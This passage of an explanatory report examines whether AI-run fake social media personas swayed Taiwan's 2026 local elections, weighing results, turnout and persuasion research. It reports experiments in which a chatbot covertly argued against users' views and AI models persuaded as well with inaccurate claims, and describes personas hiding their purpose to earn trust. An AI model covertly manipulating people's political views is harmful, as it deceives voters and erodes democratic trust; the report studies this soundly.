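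| Taiwanese security agencies | Content farms and Facebook pages | Dozens of scholars' names | Helped to spread material; other uses unclear | Set up by Beijing |
| Doublethink Lab | Threads accounts, mostly critical of the DPP | Thousands of posts; more than 25 million views for 100 accounts | Unclear | Suspected link to China |
| Taiwan AI Labs and the German Institute Taipei | Accounts promoting Blue Sky 1010 | 641 accounts; up to 90 per cent of posts in the last 72 hours | Accounts sent users to Meta AI | Highly local; operator unnamed |

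## Whether such accounts change votes

Investigators of the 2026 campaign counted accounts, videos and views, but none measured whether the accounts changed votes. Evidence on that question has to come from the election results and from research on persuasion, most of it done outside Taiwan.

### The results of 28 November

The KMT won 11 of the 22 city and county posts, down from 14 in 2022, while the DPP won 10 and an independent won one. But the DPP received more votes across Taiwan, 48.0 per cent to the KMT's 46.9, according to Sondagio's *Taiwan local elections 2026 results* (2026). On election night it was on course to win the island-wide vote for the first time since 2014, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s ruling DPP concedes Taipei race, gains key cities* (2026). In Taipei, Chiang Wan-an kept the mayoralty for the KMT with 53.74 per cent of the vote to Puma Shen's 45.69.

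Most of the suspect accounts attacked the DPP, but neither the party's gains nor Shen's defeat shows whether they changed votes, because nobody knows how people would have voted without them. The DPP might have won 11 localities instead of ten, or Shen might have lost by the same margin. His defeat needs no special explanation, because Taipei has traditionally been a KMT stronghold (Wu, 2026, *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections*).

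The difference between the polls and the result could reflect a late swing against Shen or an error in the polls. Surveys in the weeks before the vote had shown him closing the gap or slightly ahead, according to Inquisitr's *Taipei Mayor Chiang Wan-an wins another term as Puma Shen concedes* (2026), yet he lost by eight points. A late swing would fit the timing of the Blue Sky 1010 attack on him, which Taiwan AI Labs judged to be largely local and which came mostly in the last three days. But the polls may also have reached too few older people, and Chiang kept the support of Taipei's older and more conservative voters, according to The Straits Times' *Taipei mayor re-elected in tight race; opponent Puma Shen concedes defeat* (2026).

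It is also hard to tell from turnout whether the accounts had any effect. Turnout was about 65 per cent across Taiwan and 72.13 per cent in Taipei, the highest of the six largest municipalities. If fake accounts were meant to keep Taipei's voters at home, most people voted anyway, but turnout might have been higher without the accounts. A referendum on nuclear power the same day also gave people a reason to vote. It passed with more than 7.43 million votes in favour, according to 日本時事新聞's *台湾統一地方選、民進党の首長が5から10に倍増 国民党11で最多、原発公投は可決* (2026).

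Two races were very close, with the leading candidates 357 votes apart in Hualien and 173 apart in Yunlin. Both counties face recounts. The DPP was ahead in Yunlin, so unless the recount reverses the result, any votes it lost there because of fake accounts did not change who won. A few persuasive posts could have swung a race this close, but so could bad weather in one township, and the vote totals would look the same in either case.

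### From a view to a changed vote

A platform counts a view when it displays a post on someone's screen, but that view can change a vote only if the viewer is eligible to vote in the right place. A resident of Kaohsiung, for example, can't vote against Shen. The viewer also has to notice the post and take it in. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "receive" step of persuasion and separates it from the "accept" step, in which the message changes what the person thinks. The new opinion then has to last until polling day and be strong enough to change what the person does. Someone who already planned to vote for the KMT and now dislikes the DPP even more will cast the same vote.

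Reach covers only the start of this sequence. Likes and shares do not add much, because people often share what they already agree with.

CNA reported 25 million views for the 100 suspected accounts that Doublethink Lab identified. That is 250,000 per account, or about 1.3 for each of Taiwan's roughly 19.65 million eligible voters. The number of people reached depends on how many times each person saw the posts, so the table below assumes three invented averages. Its last column uses a benchmark from *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), which cites research finding that campaign adverts moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

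| Average views per person (invented) | People reached | Share of electorate | Votes changed at 0.7 per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000,000 | 25% | 35,000 |
| 20 | 1,250,000 | 6% | 8,750 |
| 100 | 250,000 | 1.3% | 1,750 |

The figures in the last column could be too high, because they assume that every viewer was eligible and voted, and that a passing post works as well as an advert. They could also be too low, because they give no extra weight to seeing many posts. Even 35,000 votes would be about 0.3 per cent of the nearly 13 million cast at 65 per cent turnout. To win Taipei, Shen would have needed about 4 per cent of voters to switch from Chiang to him. An effect of the size in the table could decide a race like Yunlin's but would be too small to change the result in most others.

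### What experiments on AI persuasion found

Conversations with AI have moved opinions much further than adverts do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments in Britain with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic.

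Compared with that group, ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours, and all the top performers could win cash prizes. The AI models still beat them, moving opinions by about 13 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers by less than seven.

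The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to messages of human length, written at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

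*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) similarly found that leading models outperformed standard campaign adverts in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. In all these studies, however, people had agreed to take part and gave the message their attention.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to covert influence. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, but one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

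The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The gap is smaller in the study's other measure, standard deviations (the normal spread in people's attitudes), where the changes were 0.034 and 0.36, a roughly tenfold difference. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect presumably had less time to fade.

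Velez and colleagues concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. Their covert chatbot could argue only when a suitable subject came up. Its arguments may have been as good as those in the open conversation but too infrequent to matter.

### How far a chatbot resembles a post in a feed

Unlike a Threads user scrolling past a post, a person talking to a chatbot has chosen to pay attention and can raise objections and get answers. The median conversation in the British experiments lasted 14 minutes, far longer than people normally spend on a post.

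In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with two AI models were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than a single AI-written message, differences of 2.9 and 3.6 points. Those figures imply that the message alone moved opinions by around 7 points, so one-way text can be persuasive when people read it. However, the participants had signed up for a study, while an operator's posts on Threads have to compete with everything else in the feed.

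If the models beat debaters by supplying more claims, an AI persona that writes two sentences at a time also has no obvious advantage over a person who does the same. AI would still let an operator run more accounts and reach more people. It could also answer hundreds of replies at length, which would be much closer to the conversations in the experiments.

Individual targeting may matter less than the alarm over GoLaxy suggested. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study of more than 42,000 people in Britain. Tailoring arguments to a person's attitudes and demographics made them only slightly more persuasive, while including more facts helped. If that holds in Taiwan, GoLaxy's files on voters would be more useful for choosing whom to contact than what to tell them.

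The covert chatbot is the best comparison for a persona that posts about food and occasionally turns to politics, because both hide their purpose and mix a little persuasion into other material. But people know a chatbot is a machine, whereas they think a persona is a fellow citizen. A persona can also bring up politics whenever its operator likes and appear to be one of many people who hold the same view. The experiment did not test these differences, which could make personas more persuasive.

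### The case that the danger is overstated

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argued that AI had not had the large effects on the 2023 and 2024 elections that many people predicted. Their main explanation is that mass persuasion is difficult with any tool. Most voters have long-standing loyalties, see an enormous amount of competing material and change their views only slightly when they learn something new.

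Strong older studies found that political campaigning had little or no effect on voters. A 2017 analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Before the 2020 presidential election, researchers removed political adverts from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks and found no effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 adverts each over eight months, with minimal impact.

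This evidence is directly relevant to the claim about Taiwan because the adverts, like most of the suspect posts, were one-way messages in a feed. It is limited, though, because Simon and Altay published in July 2025, before most of the persuasion experiments described above. The field studies are also American, and several concern races in which voters knew the candidates well. Voters usually know much less about township council candidates, so a rumour could do more damage there. Viewers can also tell that an advert is an advert, while a persona's operator tries to hide the motive.

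In September 2026, Simon accepted that AI models had become persuasive but argued that getting people's attention was the harder problem. He cited an estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is too small to transform an election by itself. A covert operator's costs might be quite different, since it doesn't pay for adverts but loses accounts whenever a platform finds them.

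Ten days before Taiwan voted, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI is better at persuasion than any human and every campaign and intelligence agency can use it, there should be visible results outside the laboratory. He found no evidence of any. This is a good argument against very large effects but a weaker one against small effects, because nobody would notice a covert campaign that moved opinion by one point without a large study designed to detect it.

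### Abstention, doubt and trusted strangers

Much of the sceptics' evidence concerns which candidate people choose. The operators may instead have wanted people not to vote, as Taiwanese officials suspected, or to lose trust in democracy, as some of the experts Chew interviewed thought.

Abstention may be easier to produce than a change of sides, since a disappointed DPP supporter does not have to start liking the KMT. The American experiment with 754 adverts per person gives this some support, because it found effects on turnout that were distinguishable from zero, though much smaller than commentators often assume. But abstention helps the operator less, since a supporter who stays at home reduces a party's margin by one vote, while one who switches to the main opponent reduces it by two.

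False information about voting could affect an election without changing anyone's opinion. Taiwan FactCheck Center describes messages that falsely told Taiwanese citizens overseas that they had to meet extra requirements to vote. Anyone who believes this may not travel home for the election. Other rumours claimed that someone had tampered with ballots or ballot boxes, which could make people doubt a result even if the rumours did not affect their own votes.

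There is also some experimental evidence that AI is better at creating doubt than conviction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a study in which AI models used personalised conversations to try to strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days but did not increase it. An operator who only wants DPP supporters to feel less sure of their party would therefore have the easier task. The result may not apply to posts, however, because the study tested conversations.

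The effects might also build up over years, too slowly for an eight-week study to detect. People are more likely to believe a claim they have heard repeatedly, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Simon and Altay doubt that it works as well outside the laboratory, and the eight-month advertising experiment supports their doubt. They also cite research in which the effect disappeared when people did not trust the source. That exception matters here because an operator who spends months posting about pets and dinners is trying to earn that trust.

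Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. A persona with a long history might gain some of that advantage, though following an account is a much weaker tie than friendship. None of these experiments tested a persona that had spent months winning people's trust, so new research would help most on this question.

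Changing people's opinions also does not guarantee that they will act differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that information-dense conversations, the best kind for changing attitudes, were less effective at producing political action. It is also harder to get someone to vote for a different mayor than to sign a petition, and harder to check whether they did.

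### What evidence there is from Taiwan

Taiwanese data on the effect of false stories is scarce. After the 2018 local elections, researchers surveyed 1,068 voters online about six false news stories from the campaign. The most widely known claimed that President Tsai had toured a flooded area in an armoured vehicle guarded by soldiers with loaded weapons, without stepping into the water to meet residents. Nearly 85 per cent of respondents had heard it before the election, but fewer than half knew the correct version on polling day.

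How well people recognised the corrections was related to how they voted. Neutral voters and those who leaned mildly towards independence recognised them less well than KMT-leaning voters did. This matters because people without firm loyalties are easier to win over. But the survey took place after the election, so it can't show which came first. Someone who had already turned against Tsai might have paid less attention to a correction in her favour. The mainstream media had also repeated the stories studied, and television reports reach people whom fake accounts would not.

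None of the 2026 investigations included a comparable survey, so none directly measured whether posts from AI-made personas changed anyone's vote, kept anyone from voting or reduced trust in the election.

### Data that could measure an effect

The easiest missing figure to obtain is the number of people who account for the views. Without running an experiment, Meta could take a list of confirmed fake accounts, such as Doublethink Lab's if Meta agreed with it, and count how many different adults in Taiwan saw their posts, how often and for how long. If 200,000 people account for most of the 25 million views, a large effect on the national vote is very unlikely.

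Estimating the posts' effect requires comparing similar people who did and did not see them. People who saw the posts probably differ from those who didn't, because a feed tends to show criticism of the DPP to people who already enjoy reading it. Meta could address this by hiding suspected accounts from a randomly chosen group of users while it investigates, then surveying those users and others about their opinions, whether they voted and which candidate they chose. The experiment would have to take place in the short period before removal, because leaving an account visible for research would be hard to defend once Meta is confident that it is fake.

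Researchers without Meta's help could recruit a panel of voters months before an election, survey them repeatedly and ask them to donate records of what appeared in their feeds. They could then check whether opinions changed after people saw the posts. This would be weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because something else might have caused both the exposure and the change, but much better than asking people afterwards what they remember. Because the ballot is secret, both the panel and the experiment would have to rely on how people say they voted.

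To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point difference on a question that splits people evenly, a simple experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group, assuming the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. An ordinary poll of about 1,000 people has a margin of error of three points. Researchers would need fewer people if they asked the same people before and after they saw the posts, because they could subtract each person's starting opinion.

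Distrust would take longer to measure, because researchers would have to ask the same people over several elections whether they thought the votes were counted honestly and whether voting was worthwhile. They would also have to record what those people saw online between elections.
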